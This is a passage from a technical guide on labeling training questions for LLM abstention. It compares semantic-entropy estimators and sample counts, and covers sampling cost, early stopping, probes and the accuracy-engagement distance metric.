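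### A cutoff belongs to one sample count

With the same model and the same cutoff of 1.0, the Paris question's average score falls on the "answer" side at n = 10 and on the "abstain" side at n = 20.

The mismatch is worse at the two ends of the scale. The highest possible entropy for n answers is ln n, when they all differ. With five answers this is 1.61, so the top three of the nine cutoffs that Tjandra and colleagues tried would never lead to a refusal. At the low end, a single differing answer adds less entropy as n grows. A cutoff of 0.25 requires all the answers to match when there are ten, but allows one to differ when there are twenty, because a 19–1 split has an entropy of only 0.20. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and the same alternative the other 5% passes this cutoff 60% of the time at n = 10 and 74% of the time at n = 20.

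*HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by ln n so that every score lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the maximum constant, but the score still depends on n because ln n keeps growing while the entropy levels off. For the ten equally likely cities, the average normalized score falls from 0.84 at n = 5 to 0.59 at n = 40. A fixed cutoff therefore becomes more lenient as n grows.

When the number of answers per question (n) changes, it is safer to pick a new cutoff that refuses the same share of pilot questions as before, as with a change of temperature. The developer only needs to draw the larger number of answers for each pilot question, since a random subset of them gives the scores at the smaller n.

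### Adding back the expected bias

The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K−1)/(2n) to the plug-in estimate, where n is the number of samples. It suits multiple-choice questions, where K is the number of options, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies it to them. If every question has four options and ten samples, the correction adds 0.15 to every score, including the scores of unanimous questions. Lowering the cutoff by 0.15 and leaving the scores uncorrected would produce the same labels.

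For an open question, the number of possible meanings, K, is unknown. One substitute is the number of observed clusters. For ten answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1, this gives K = 4, and the Miller–Madow correction raises the entropy estimate from 1.09 to 1.24. But this count omits the meanings that were never sampled, which cause much of the bias. Even if K were known, according to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), the worst-case error of both the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates would not shrink to zero if the number of samples, n, grew only in proportion to K, so both need many more samples than there are meanings.

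### Estimating what the sample missed

A different family of corrections starts from the answers that came up only once. Take the split 6, 2, 1, 1 again. Set each answer aside in turn and check whether its meaning appears among the other nine. For eight of the ten it does, but for Rome and Marseille it doesn't. This suggests that a further answer would have a new meaning about 20% of the time. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the total probability of the meanings already seen, is

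$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n} = 1-\frac{2}{10} = 0.8$$

where f₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one answer, or singletons.

The Chao–Shen estimator, which comes from ecologists' attempts to measure the diversity of species, uses this figure in two steps. First, it multiplies each observed share by the coverage, so Paris drops from 0.6 to 0.48 and the four shares add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2 for meanings not yet seen. Second, it divides each cluster's term in the entropy formula by the probability that a cluster of that size would appear at all in n draws:

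$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{j}\frac{\hat C\hat p_j\ln(\hat C\hat p_j)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_j)^n}$$

Here p̂ⱼ is the observed share of cluster j. An answer with probability 0.08 appears in only 57% of ten-answer samples. When it does appear, dividing its term by 0.57 gives it extra weight to make up for answers of similar probability that did not appear.

| Answer | Count | Adjusted share | Term before division | Chance of appearing | Term after division |
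|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Marseille | 1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The last column adds up to 1.42, compared with a plug-in estimate of 1.09. Whether 1.42 is closer to the truth depends on what the model would answer if sampled further. If the four cities are its only possible answers, with exactly these frequencies, the plug-in estimate happens to be exact and the correction is off by a third of a nat. The correction is meant to work on average over many samples, and the developer can't tell from a single sample whether this is such a case.

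### Where the singleton count fails

If all ten answers differ, every cluster is a singleton and the estimated coverage is 0. The Chao–Shen formula then becomes 0 · ln 0 divided by 0, which numerical software typically evaluates as "not a number". Comparing that value with a cutoff yields "false", so code that labels a question "abstain" only when its entropy exceeds the cutoff would label the questions with the most scattered answers "answer".

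Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by setting f₁ to n − 1 in this case. With ten answers, the coverage becomes 0.1 and the entropy 4.82, roughly that of 124 equally likely answers. The size of this number comes from the workaround, since ten different answers aren't enough to distinguish a model with 50 possible answers from one with 5,000. The exact value hardly matters for labeling, because such a question should be a refusal under any sensible cutoff.

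The opposite failure occurs when no answer is a singleton. The estimated coverage is then 1, and the estimator barely changes the entropy. A 5–5 split has an entropy of 0.69 before and after the correction. Ten identical answers still get an entropy of 0, even though a model that answers Paris 90% of the time will give identical answers in 35% of sets of ten samples.

Entailment errors also distort the entropy estimate most when they create singletons. Suppose that ten answers all mean Paris, but the entailment model wrongly puts one of them in its own cluster. The plug-in entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, and the Chao–Shen estimate rises to 0.53 because its formula uses singletons to correct for unseen meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, acknowledge that such clustering errors can push the final estimate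 above the true value, even though the plug-in formula tends to underestimate it.

### Tests against 100 samples

McCabe and colleagues measured how much the corrections help on real model outputs. They sampled answers at T = 1.0 from five models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, which are general; BioASQ, which is biomedical; and POTATO, a small set they made of questions with many correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared estimates from ten samples with a reference, the semantic entropy from 100 samples.

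Besides the plug-in and Chao–Shen estimators they tested a hybrid of their own. It estimates the number of possible meanings in two ways and takes the larger figure. One estimate divides the number of observed clusters by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 4/0.8 = 5 for the split 6, 2, 1, 1. The other treats the answers as points in a network, with links weighted by the entailment model's probabilities, and calculates an effective number of clusters that need not be whole. If every answer is a singleton, the hybrid uses the second estimate alone, so the formula doesn't break down. It then divides the observed number of clusters by the estimated number of meanings and uses the result as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula. (This treats the fraction of meanings seen as if it were their share of the probability. The two are equal only when all meanings are equally likely.)

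The table gives the mean squared error for each dataset, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Average | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and on average it halved the plug-in's error. But a mean squared error of 0.51 still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 nats, nearly three times the 0.25 spacing between Tjandra and colleagues' cutoffs. The reference is also likely to be too low for questions with hundreds of possible answers, because a hundred samples are too few for them and the reference weights clusters by the probabilities of the sampled answers, which McCabe and colleagues found underestimates entropy nearly as much as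 counting does. They defend using a hundred samples by showing that, well before the hundredth, each further batch of ten adds little information about the distribution.

On three POTATO questions, the hybrid estimate for Gemma-3-12B was about ten times too large. In each case the model's 100 answers had only two meanings, and the rare one happened to appear in the first ten. A 99–1 split has an entropy of 0.06, but the first ten answers split 9–1. For that split, the plug-in formula gives 0.33, and a formula that treats the singleton as evidence of meanings not yet seen gives 0.53 or more.

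### Better entropy estimates, similar detection

These corrections help less if a developer only wants to separate right answers from wrong ones. McCabe and colleagues also ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they detected wrong answers. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while the plug-in and Chao–Shen estimates both ranked between seventh and eleventh. Chao–Shen had removed a third of the squared error but didn't clearly improve detection. The hybrid did improve it, though possibly because it uses entailment probabilities and not because it corrects for bias, since the network-based count of meanings ranked between first and third on its own.

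*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) provides a clearer test because it compares more estimators on both tasks. Its method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the meanings not yet seen. It starts with a guess m, scales the observed shares down to a total of 1 − m, and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates the probability mass that a sample of size n would be expected to miss under that distribution, and adjusts m until it equals that value. For the split 6, 2, 1, 1 and two unseen meanings, the solution is about 0.17. Using 0.83 as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula gives an entropy of 1.42, the same as before to two decimals. If all the answers agree, SENECA gives 0, like the plug-in estimator.

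The first test used 72 simulated distributions, from eight families with between 2 and 50 categories, and drew ten samples from each 1,000 times. With ten categories or fewer, the choice of estimator made little difference. The typical error, averaged over the families, was about 0.35 nats for the plug-in, 0.29 for Chao–Shen and 0.28 for SENECA. With 20 to 50 categories, the errors rose to 1.18, 0.69 and 0.52. A simpler formula due to Grassberger, which replaces the logarithms of the counts with a short list of fixed numbers, did better than Chao–Shen in this range, with an error of 0.61. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares towards an even distribution, barely improved on the plug-in, with an error of 1.10.

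They then used the same estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two others all had a higher combined AUROC than the plug-in, but they differed from one another by at most about 0.00055. James–Stein detected wrong answers practically as well as SENECA, despite having twice its error in the harder simulations. McCabe and Huang point out that detection depends on ranking the questions and doesn't strictly test how accurately a method estimates entropy. A variant of SENECA that uses the network-based count of meanings did better than the standard version, which again suggests that the entailment probabilities contain useful information that the cluster counts omit.

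### A Bayesian estimate that uses answer probabilities

Gains are larger when the sample is very small and the developer has access to the probability of each sampled answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) starts with a prior belief about the distribution over meanings and updates it with the observed counts. The score is the average entropy under the updated belief.

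Suppose the prior adds one imaginary answer for each possible meaning. For the split 6, 2, 1, 1, the expected entropy is then 1.13 if there are four possible meanings and 1.82 if there are ten. The assumed number of meanings matters more than most of the corrections above. Ciosek and colleagues learn a distribution for this number from 200 training questions with 100 sampled answers each, and average over it. This takes 20,000 sampled answers, enough to label 2,000 questions with ten samples each, but it doesn't require reference answers.

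The answer probabilities rule out many of the distributions that the counts allow. If the model assigns the exact string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the meaning Paris must have a probability of at least 0.95, since other wordings can only add to it. With four possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed about 0.25, and the developer knows this after a single sample. For long answers the constraint is weak, because even a confident model spreads its probability over many wordings.

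They tested the method on three models and four question sets. With two samples per question, the AUROC averaged 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the plug-in. With five samples, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76. The gap is large at n = 2 partly because the plug-in can then take only two values, 0 and 0.69, so it can't rank the questions within either group. They report matching the detection quality of earlier versions of semantic entropy with 59% of the samples. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which blends a Good–Turing estimate with a network-based one and doesn't need answer probabilities, also reports gains mainly at the smallest sample counts.

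### Less bias, more variance

An estimator can be closer to the true entropy on average but further from it on most individual questions. Arora and colleagues give the standard decomposition of mean squared error into squared bias plus variance. Grassberger notes that every entropy estimator is biased at a finite sample size, and that trying to push the bias towards zero makes the random error grow very large.

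If the model answers a question with Paris 90% of the time and Lyon 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33. Ten samples split 10–0 35% of the time, 9–1 39% of the time and 8–2 19% of the time. For these splits, the plug-in gives 0, 0.33 and 0.50, while Chao–Shen gives 0, 0.53 and 0.54. Over all possible samples, the plug-in averages 0.27 and Chao–Shen 0.35, so the correction cuts the bias by about half. But Chao–Shen estimates also vary more, so the typical error rises from 0.22 to 0.26.

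Correcting for bias becomes more worthwhile as the number of possible answers grows. In simulations with ten samples, Arora and colleagues found that Miller–Madow (with the true K) had the lowest mean squared error for distributions over five categories, the jackknife for those over ten, and Chao–Shen for those over 100 or 1,000. The jackknife estimates the bias by recomputing the entropy with each sample left out in turn. These results don't show which estimator to use on a trivia dataset, where one question may have a single plausible answer and the next may have hundreds.

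Correction improves the entropy estimate most on the questions whose labels need it least. The ten-city question averages 1.77 without correction, so a cutoff of 1.0 will almost always label it a refusal. The extra variance can do harm on questions like the 90% one, whose true entropy is near the lowest cutoffs.

### When a correction changes the labels

As with temperature, a correction that keeps the questions in the same order doesn't change the labels under R-Tuning-U's half rule. Under a fixed cutoff, moving the cutoff could make the same changes to the labels as the correction. Tjandra and colleagues' search over nine cutoffs would already have most of the effect of such a correction.

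The Chao–Shen correction sometimes changes how questions rank, because it depends on the number of answers that appear only once as well as on the plug-in entropy. A 5–5 split has a plug-in entropy of 0.69 and an 8–1–1 split has 0.64, but after correction the values are 0.69 and 1.00. The higher estimate for the 8–1–1 split may well be closer to the true entropy, since two answers that each appear once suggest that further sampling would produce more new ones. It is a doubtful guide to abstention, though, because an answer given eight times out of ten seems more likely to be correct than either answer in an even split.

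The effect on a whole set of labels can be large. At n = 10, twelve of the 42 possible splits have a plug-in entropy below 1.0. Chao–Shen moves six of them above 1.0, all those with three or more clusters. With a cutoff of 1.0, a question is then labeled "answer" exactly when its samples form at most two clusters, whatever their sizes. Raising the cutoff to 1.2 brings back most of the lost splits, but it also labels a 4–3–3 split "answer" (1.11) while a 7–1–1–1 split remains "abstain" (1.43). The plug-in estimates reverse that order, at 1.09 for 4–3–3 and 0.94 for 7–1–1–1.

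When every question in a dataset has the same n, the plug-in estimate with a cutoff chosen at that n is therefore a sensible default. Published tests give little evidence that a correction based on counts alone would pick better questions to refuse, and none of them trained a model on the corrected labels. The case for correcting is stronger when sample counts differ, for instance because the developer stopped early on easy questions. A single cutoff on the plug-in estimate would then be stricter for some questions than for others. The share of samples that agree with a separately drawn standard response avoids this problem, because its average is the same for any sample count fixed in advance. With only two or three samples per question and access to answer probabilities, the Bayesian estimate is worth the trouble of fitting its prior.

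## Estimating and reducing the cost of labeling a large dataset

Labeling takes money or time to read prompts, generate answers, and compare the answers' meanings with a second model. When answers are short, all three steps can take so little that economizing is hardly worthwhile. Generating long reasoning answers takes far more money or time than the other two steps.

### A formula and three examples

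For Q questions with n samples each, the cost is

$$C = Q\,(c_p\,r\,P + c_g\,n\,L + c_e\,E)$$

P is the prompt length in tokens, r is the number of times the inference engine processes the prompt, L is the average answer length, and E is the number of entailment calls per question. The constants c_p, c_g and c_e are the costs of one prompt token, one generated token and one entailment call.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions with 150-token prompts and draws ten 20-token answers to each. The model generates 100,000 × 10 × 20 = 20 million tokens. It processes 15 million prompt tokens if the engine processes each prompt once, and 150 million if the engine processes the prompt again for every sample. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 calls, or 9 million for the dataset. The table also includes a larger sample count and a longer answer.

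| Samples and answer length | Prompt tokens, read once | Prompt tokens, reread | Generated tokens | Entailment calls, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10, 20 tokens | 15 million | 150 million | 20 million | 9 million |
| n = 40, 20 tokens | 15 million | 600 million | 80 million | 156 million |
| n = 10, 2,000 tokens | 15 million | 150 million | 2 billion | 9 million |

The standard response adds one more answer per question. Going from 10 to 40 samples multiplies the generated tokens by about 4 but the possible pairwise comparisons by about 17, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of samples.

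At round, illustrative prices of $0.10 per million prompt tokens and $0.40 per million generated tokens, the short answers cost $8 to generate. The prompts cost $1.50 if the engine reads them once, or $15 if it rereads them. The 2,000-token answers cost $800.

McCabe and Huang ran five language models on six question sets of up to 1,000 questions each. They sampled ten answers of up to 100 tokens per question from each model, nearly 300,000 answers in total, and estimate that this took 30 to 35 GPU-hours. Clustering the answers took about three more days on a CPU, or roughly nine seconds for each set of ten answers.

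For 100,000 questions, that scales to 100 to 120 GPU-hours and ten days of clustering. This estimate is rough because their models ranged from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and they used several kinds of GPU. A developer will get a better estimate by timing the whole pipeline on 1,000 pilot questions and multiplying by 100. If clustering is the bottleneck, as it may have been for McCabe and Huang, moving the entailment model to a GPU helps more than drawing fewer answers.

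### Fewer and cheaper comparisons

Greedy clustering of ten answers rarely needs all 45 pairwise comparisons, because an answer that has joined a cluster needs no further comparisons. It makes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ.

For the Le Bas question, with answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1, the number of comparisons depends on the order of the answers. It is 13 if a Paris answer comes first and a Lyon answer opens the next cluster, 29 in the worst order, and 16 on average. Skipping the reverse entailment check whenever the forward one fails also reduces the work, leaving about 22 model calls instead of the 90 needed to check every pair in both directions. However, each answer is compared only with the first one in a cluster, so an oddly worded first answer can split a group that comparing every pair would have kept together.

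Merging identical strings first further reduces the number of pairs to compare. If the ten short answers consist of only four distinct strings, they form at most six pairs. Ye and colleagues used exact string matching alone for function calls, partly because entailment models take a lot of compute and partly because those models clustered such structured output badly. For sentences, string matching can only be a first step.

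A developer who scores by agreement share doesn't need clusters. Comparing each sample with the standard response takes at most 20 calls per question at n = 10 and 80 at n = 40, while comparing all pairs takes 90 and 1,560. However, the developer can't compute entropy later without going back to cluster the answers.

The entailment model can be small. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o-mini's answers to their POTATO questions by meaning, then measured how often several automatic methods agreed with that person on whether two answers meant the same thing. On questions whose answers had more than one meaning, a small entailment model agreed on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. On questions whose answers all meant the same thing, the figures were 89% and 80%. GPT-4o-mini did better on another measure of clustering quality, so the two are roughly equal.

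They also tried embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers so that similar answers lie close together. This takes one model call per answer instead of one or two per pair, so n = 40 requires 4 million calls instead of up to 156 million. With a well-chosen distance for joining answers, agreement with the annotator was 82% and 79%. Doubling that distance lowered the first figure to 66%, so anyone using embeddings has to tune the distance on hand-sorted answers.

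### Reading each prompt once

When a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of internal vectors for each token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an inference engine can keep them in memory (the key-value cache) and reuse them for all ten answers. McCabe and Huang did this where they could. In the example, reusing the vectors avoids processing 135 million of the 150 million prompt tokens and doesn't change the distribution of answers. Caching the answers themselves would return the same sample ten times.

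The saving conflicts with the earlier advice to spread samples over several prompts. If every sample has its own newly drawn examples, the engine has nothing to reuse and must process all 150 million tokens. A compromise is to fix ten sets of examples in advance, use them for every question and put the question last. If the question takes up 30 of each prompt's 150 tokens, the engine can process the other 120 once per set and reuse them for the entire dataset. It then processes about 30 million tokens, as long as the ten sets stay in memory.

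### Stopping once the label can't change

Suppose the rule is "answer if at least five of ten samples match the standard response". After five matches the label must be "answer", and after six failures it must be "abstain", so the developer can stop at either point and get the same label that all ten samples would have given.

A question with a true share of 0.95 needs 5.3 samples on average. The average is 7.0 at a true share of 0.7, 8.3 at 0.5 and 6.7 at 0.1. If true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the overall average is 7.1 samples, 29% fewer than the full 10.

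Stopping early saves different amounts under other rules. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule, sampling can stop at the first wrong answer. A question the model gets right half the time needs two samples on average, one it gets right 95% of the time needs eight, and every question that passes needs all ten. Under an entropy cutoff of 1.0 with n = 10, seven answers with the same meaning guarantee the label "answer", because the entropy is at most 0.94 even if the other three all differ. Five answers with different meanings guarantee "abstain".

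Stopping early may not save money if the engine discards the prompt's vectors while it waits for each answer to be compared, because it must then reread the prompt before sampling the next one. Suppose the developer draws five answers to every question at once and then continues one at a time, rereading the prompt each time. With evenly spread shares, stopping early avoids 5.8 million generated tokens but adds about 32 million prompt tokens. At the prices above, the developer would pay $3.15 to save $2.32. With 2,000-token answers, the same rule avoids 580 million generated tokens, worth $232, for the same $3.15.

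Early stopping also leaves the developer with less data, though the labels are the same. The developer can't later try a different cutoff, split the samples to measure label flips, or compute entropies that are comparable between questions. The agreement share also becomes biased, because the sample count is no longer fixed in advance. At a true share of 0.7, the matches divided by the samples drawn average 0.73. For the five-of-ten rule, the share of matches among all answers except the last is an unbiased estimate.

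### A second round for borderline questions

A developer can draw more samples for the hard questions instead of fewer for the easy ones. One plan is to draw ten answers to every question, draw another 30 for questions with four, five or six matches, and label those questions using all 40. If the true share of matching answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, three questions in eleven go to the second round.

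| Plan | Average samples per question | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for every question | 10 | 12.3% |
| 10, then 30 more after 4 to 6 matches | 18 | 7.0% |
| 10, then 30 more after 3 to 7 matches | 24 | 6.4% |
| 40 for every question | 40 | 6.3% |

Sending only questions with three to seven matches to the second round gives nearly the accuracy of 40 samples per question with 60% of the compute. The plan saves even more when most true shares lie near 0 or 1, as they probably do in trivia, because fewer questions need the extra samples.

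Most of the remaining errors are unavoidable and involve questions very near the cutoff, while a few come from questions that looked clear in the first round. If a developer scores by entropy, each round needs its own cutoff, because a plug-in estimate from 40 answers is higher on average than one from ten.

### Stopping when the label is probably right

The rules so far stop only when the remaining samples can no longer change the label. Accepting a small risk of a different label saves more samples. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in a related problem, self-consistency, where a model answers a question many times and the most common answer becomes its final one. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposes stopping as soon as the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead.

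Their method, Adaptive-Consistency, looks at the counts of the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂. If the method starts with no preference between them, its belief about the leader's share of their combined probability follows a Beta distribution. The probability that the leader is truly ahead is

$$P = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\;v_2+1)$$

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, available in any statistics library. Sampling stops when P exceeds 0.95. Four identical answers are enough, since P is then 1 − 1/32, or 0.97. With Paris ahead of Lyon by six to two, P is 0.91 and sampling continues. (The integral that Aggarwal and colleagues print lacks its normalizing constant and would never reach 0.95. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the complete form.)

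On 17 reasoning and coding datasets, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. These reductions were usually measured against a baseline of 40 samples. The method still drew ten samples on average with GPT-3.5-Turbo and almost 22 with Vicuna-13B, so a developer who had planned to draw only ten shouldn't expect a reduction that large.

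The calculation itself takes 0.03 milliseconds per check, or 30 seconds for a million checks. A version that uses every answer's count performed about as well but took 101 milliseconds per check, or 28 hours for a million.

#### From the leading answer to the cutoff

Adaptive-Consistency needs a change before it can be used for labeling, because it checks which answer leads, not how large that answer's share is. If 30% of the model's answers are Paris and the rest are spread over dozens of cities, Paris soon has a secure lead, but under the half rule the question should still be labeled a refusal.

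Instead, the developer can let v₁ be the number of samples that match the standard response and v₂ the number that don't. P is the probability that the true share of matching samples is above one half, and the developer stops sampling when P rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.05. When this rule is added to the five-of-ten rule, sampling also stops if the first four answers all match or all fail to match. If the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average number of samples per question drops from 7.1 to 6.4, and 0.3% of the labels change.

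A strict cutoff means that "answer" labels require many more samples. To be 95% sure that the true share is above 0.9, the developer needs 28 matches in a row.

Checking after every draw also raises the rate of false positives unless the procedure corrects for repeated tests, as *ConSol* (2025) points out. For a question with a true share just under 0.5, the chance of having stopped with a wrong "answer" label is 6% after four draws, when all four answers match, and 11% by the tenth draw, even though each check requires 95% confidence. Over a whole dataset, if the true shares are spread evenly, at most 5% of the labels from early stops are wrong, because questions near the cutoff are a minority.

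*ConSol* instead uses the sequential probability ratio test, which controls the error rate even when results are checked after every sample. In a version for labeling, the developer picks two shares of matches to tell apart, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Each match multiplies the likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 by 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5. Sampling stops when one share is at least 19 times as likely as the other, which happens here when matches outnumber failures by eight, or the reverse. If the true share is 0.6, this takes 37 samples on average and gives the wrong label 4% of the time. A fixed sample count would have to be about 65 for an error rate of 5%. If the true share is 0.5, the test takes 64 samples on average, so the developer should set a maximum.

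Newer methods offer guarantees that hold no matter how often the developer checks. According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), one of them, MMC, certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, which is close to what the half rule requires. With all of these methods, the number of samples still grows with the inverse square of the distance to the cutoff.

Ciosek and colleagues apply adaptive sampling to entropy. Their Bayesian method gives both an average and a variance for the entropy estimate, and it keeps sampling until the variance is low enough, so harder questions get more samples. (The paper prints the inequality for this stopping rule backwards, so code that follows it literally would stop while the estimate was still uncertain.) For labeling, the rule draws some unnecessary samples, because an imprecise estimate of 2.2 nats may already be far enough above a cutoff of 1.0 to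 settle the label. Stopping once the cutoff is outside the range of plausible values would take fewer samples.

### Predicting the label without sampling

The log-probability of the standard response is the uncertainty score that needs the least compute, because the engine can return it with the response at no extra compute. In Ye and colleagues' function-calling tests, the probability of a single greedy answer performed at least as well as semantic entropy from ten samples. On their four solvable task types combined, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy.

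This doesn't seem to carry over to ordinary questions. Ciosek and colleagues found that the probability of one low-temperature answer had an average AUROC of 0.64 over three models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SVAMP, while plug-in entropy from five samples reached 0.76. A likely reason is that a function call has few correct forms, whereas a full-sentence answer can be worded in many ways. Prompting for short answers may narrow the gap, and a developer can check this on the pilot questions.

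*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes at each layer) whether semantic entropy is high or low. The probe works even on the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything. After training it on a few thousand sampled questions, a developer could label the rest by running the model on their prompts, which total 15 million tokens in the example, without generating or comparing answers.

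The probe inherits any errors in the entropies it was trained on and adds its own. Unlike sampling noise, these errors may affect a whole type of question in the same direction, and drawing more samples for the training questions won't necessarily fix that. The probe is also specific to one model, prompt and temperature, and it needs access to hidden states, which hosted models usually don't expose.

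Probes trained directly on whether answers were correct did better than entropy probes on questions like the training ones, and worse on unfamiliar tasks. A labeler usually trains and applies the probe on questions from the same dataset, where the correctness probe does better, but training that probe requires reference answers. McCabe and colleagues also cite doubts about whether signals of truthfulness in hidden states generalize. Using either probe to decide which questions get more samples is safer, because the labels still come from the model's answers and a poor prediction mainly wastes samples.

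### More questions or more samples

A budget of a million answers covers 100,000 questions with ten samples each, 200,000 with five or 25,000 with 40. Taking fewer samples per question produces more wrong labels but gives the model more questions to learn from. The better choice depends on whether fine-tuning can average out the errors.

Suppose that it can, so that the model learns from many similar questions how often it agrees with itself on questions of that kind. Let σ_q² be the variance of the true share among such questions, and v the average of p(1 − p). The average agreement share over Q questions then has variance

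$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right)$$

For a fixed total Qn, this is smallest at n = 1, because the developer learns less about the group from a second sample of the same question than from a first sample of a new one.

New questions aren't free, though. If each one costs as much as k samples before any sampling begins, the best sample count is

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,v}{\sigma_q^2}}$$

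For evenly spread shares, v is 1/6 and σ_q² is 1/12, so n* is the square root of 2k. At the illustrative prices, reading the prompt and generating the standard response cost about as much as three samples, which gives an n* of 2.4. Ten samples would be best if a question cost as much as 50 samples, for instance because someone has to write it or fine-tuning on it is expensive.

This argument favors small samples too strongly. With n = 1, a question with a true share of 0.6 gets the label "abstain" 40% of the time, and the cutoff has no effect. The formula also describes averages over many questions, so it is unsuitable for choosing n for a test set, where each individual label matters. Still, it suggests that a developer with plenty of unused questions should consider labeling twice as many questions with five samples each before moving from ten samples to 20. Someone who has already labeled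 all 87,622 TriviaQA training questions can use a larger budget only for more samples or another dataset.

The number of samples can vary by question. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes BlendASC, which shares one budget across a set of questions and gives more samples to those that are more uncertain than the rest. For labeling, uncertainty should mean uncertainty about the label, or a question with ten different answers would get samples it doesn't need. The developer also needs a maximum per question, since otherwise the few questions almost exactly on the cutoff, whose labels matter least, could use most of the budget.

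### Leaving borderline questions out

Dropping uncertain questions takes less compute than drawing more samples to settle their labels. In the earlier example with evenly spread shares, leaving out questions with four to six matches in ten lowered the error rate about as much as drawing 100 samples for every question. To end up with 100,000 questions, the developer has to start with 137,500 and draw 1.4 million answers, while the 100-sample plan requires 10 million.

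Early stopping also works here. Sampling can stop at seven matches or seven failures, which decide the label, or at four of each, when the question is certain to be dropped. This takes an average of 8.4 samples per question.

The resulting training set differs from the original in its mix of questions and labels, as well as its error rate. Questions with true shares between 0.4 and 0.6 fall from 20% of the set to 10%. Some remain because a question at 0.5 gets seven or more matches, or three or fewer, about a third of the time. Under the five-of-ten rule, 55% of the evenly spread questions get the label "answer", since ties count in favor of answering. In the resulting set, 50% of the questions have that label.

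In a real dataset the shift could be larger and in either direction, so the developer should compare the proportion of refusals before and after dropping the middle-scoring questions. Checking which topics lose the most questions is also useful. If the model's recall is partial for dates but all-or-nothing for capitals, the dropped questions will be mainly about dates, which leaves few training examples of when to refuse a date question.

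An and Xu's filter does nearly the opposite, removing the questions on which the model's answers mostly agree. That suits a method that rewards the model for expressing doubt about individual answers, but a developer who wants clean "answer" and "abstain" labels would lose the most reliable ones. If the borderline questions seem worth keeping, the two-round plan retains them and uses an average of 18 to 24 samples per question.

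## What these choices do to the trained model's refusals

Better labels help only if the fine-tuned model then declines the right questions, and retraining the model tests this directly. Researchers have retrained models with different cutoffs, answer-matching methods and numbers of answers per question. None of the studies described here retrained a model while varying sample count, temperature and labeling prompt one at a time, but their results still show a good deal about what happens when a labeling choice changes the share of training questions marked "abstain".

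### Scoring a model that can refuse

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor measure of abstention. Tjandra and colleagues compare a model that answers 2,500 questions and gets 70% right with one that answers only ten and also gets 70% right. By that measure the two are equal, though the second is nearly useless. They propose the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) instead:

$$\mathrm{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

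D is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and I the number of incorrect ones. Lower is better. A model that gets everything right scores 0, and one that gets everything wrong scores 1. (The paper's sentence on these extremes has them the wrong way round.)

If a model never refuses, D − C equals I and the AED is its error rate. A model that refuses every question scores √½, or about 0.71, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 71% wrong.

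The AED also implies a view about which questions deserve a refusal. Let i be the fraction of questions answered wrongly and m the fraction not answered correctly, whether wrong or refused. Refusing one more question, which the model would get right with probability p, lowers the AED only if

$$p < \frac{i}{i+m}$$

For a model that never refuses, i equals m and the limit is one half. If the model refuses 30% of questions and gets 20% wrong, the limit falls to 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. A developer who picks the cutoff with the lowest AED will therefore get a model that refuses fairly few questions. Where a wrong answer does much more damage than a refusal, as in medicine, a stricter cutoff may be better despite its higher AED.

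### Nine entropy cutoffs and two prompts

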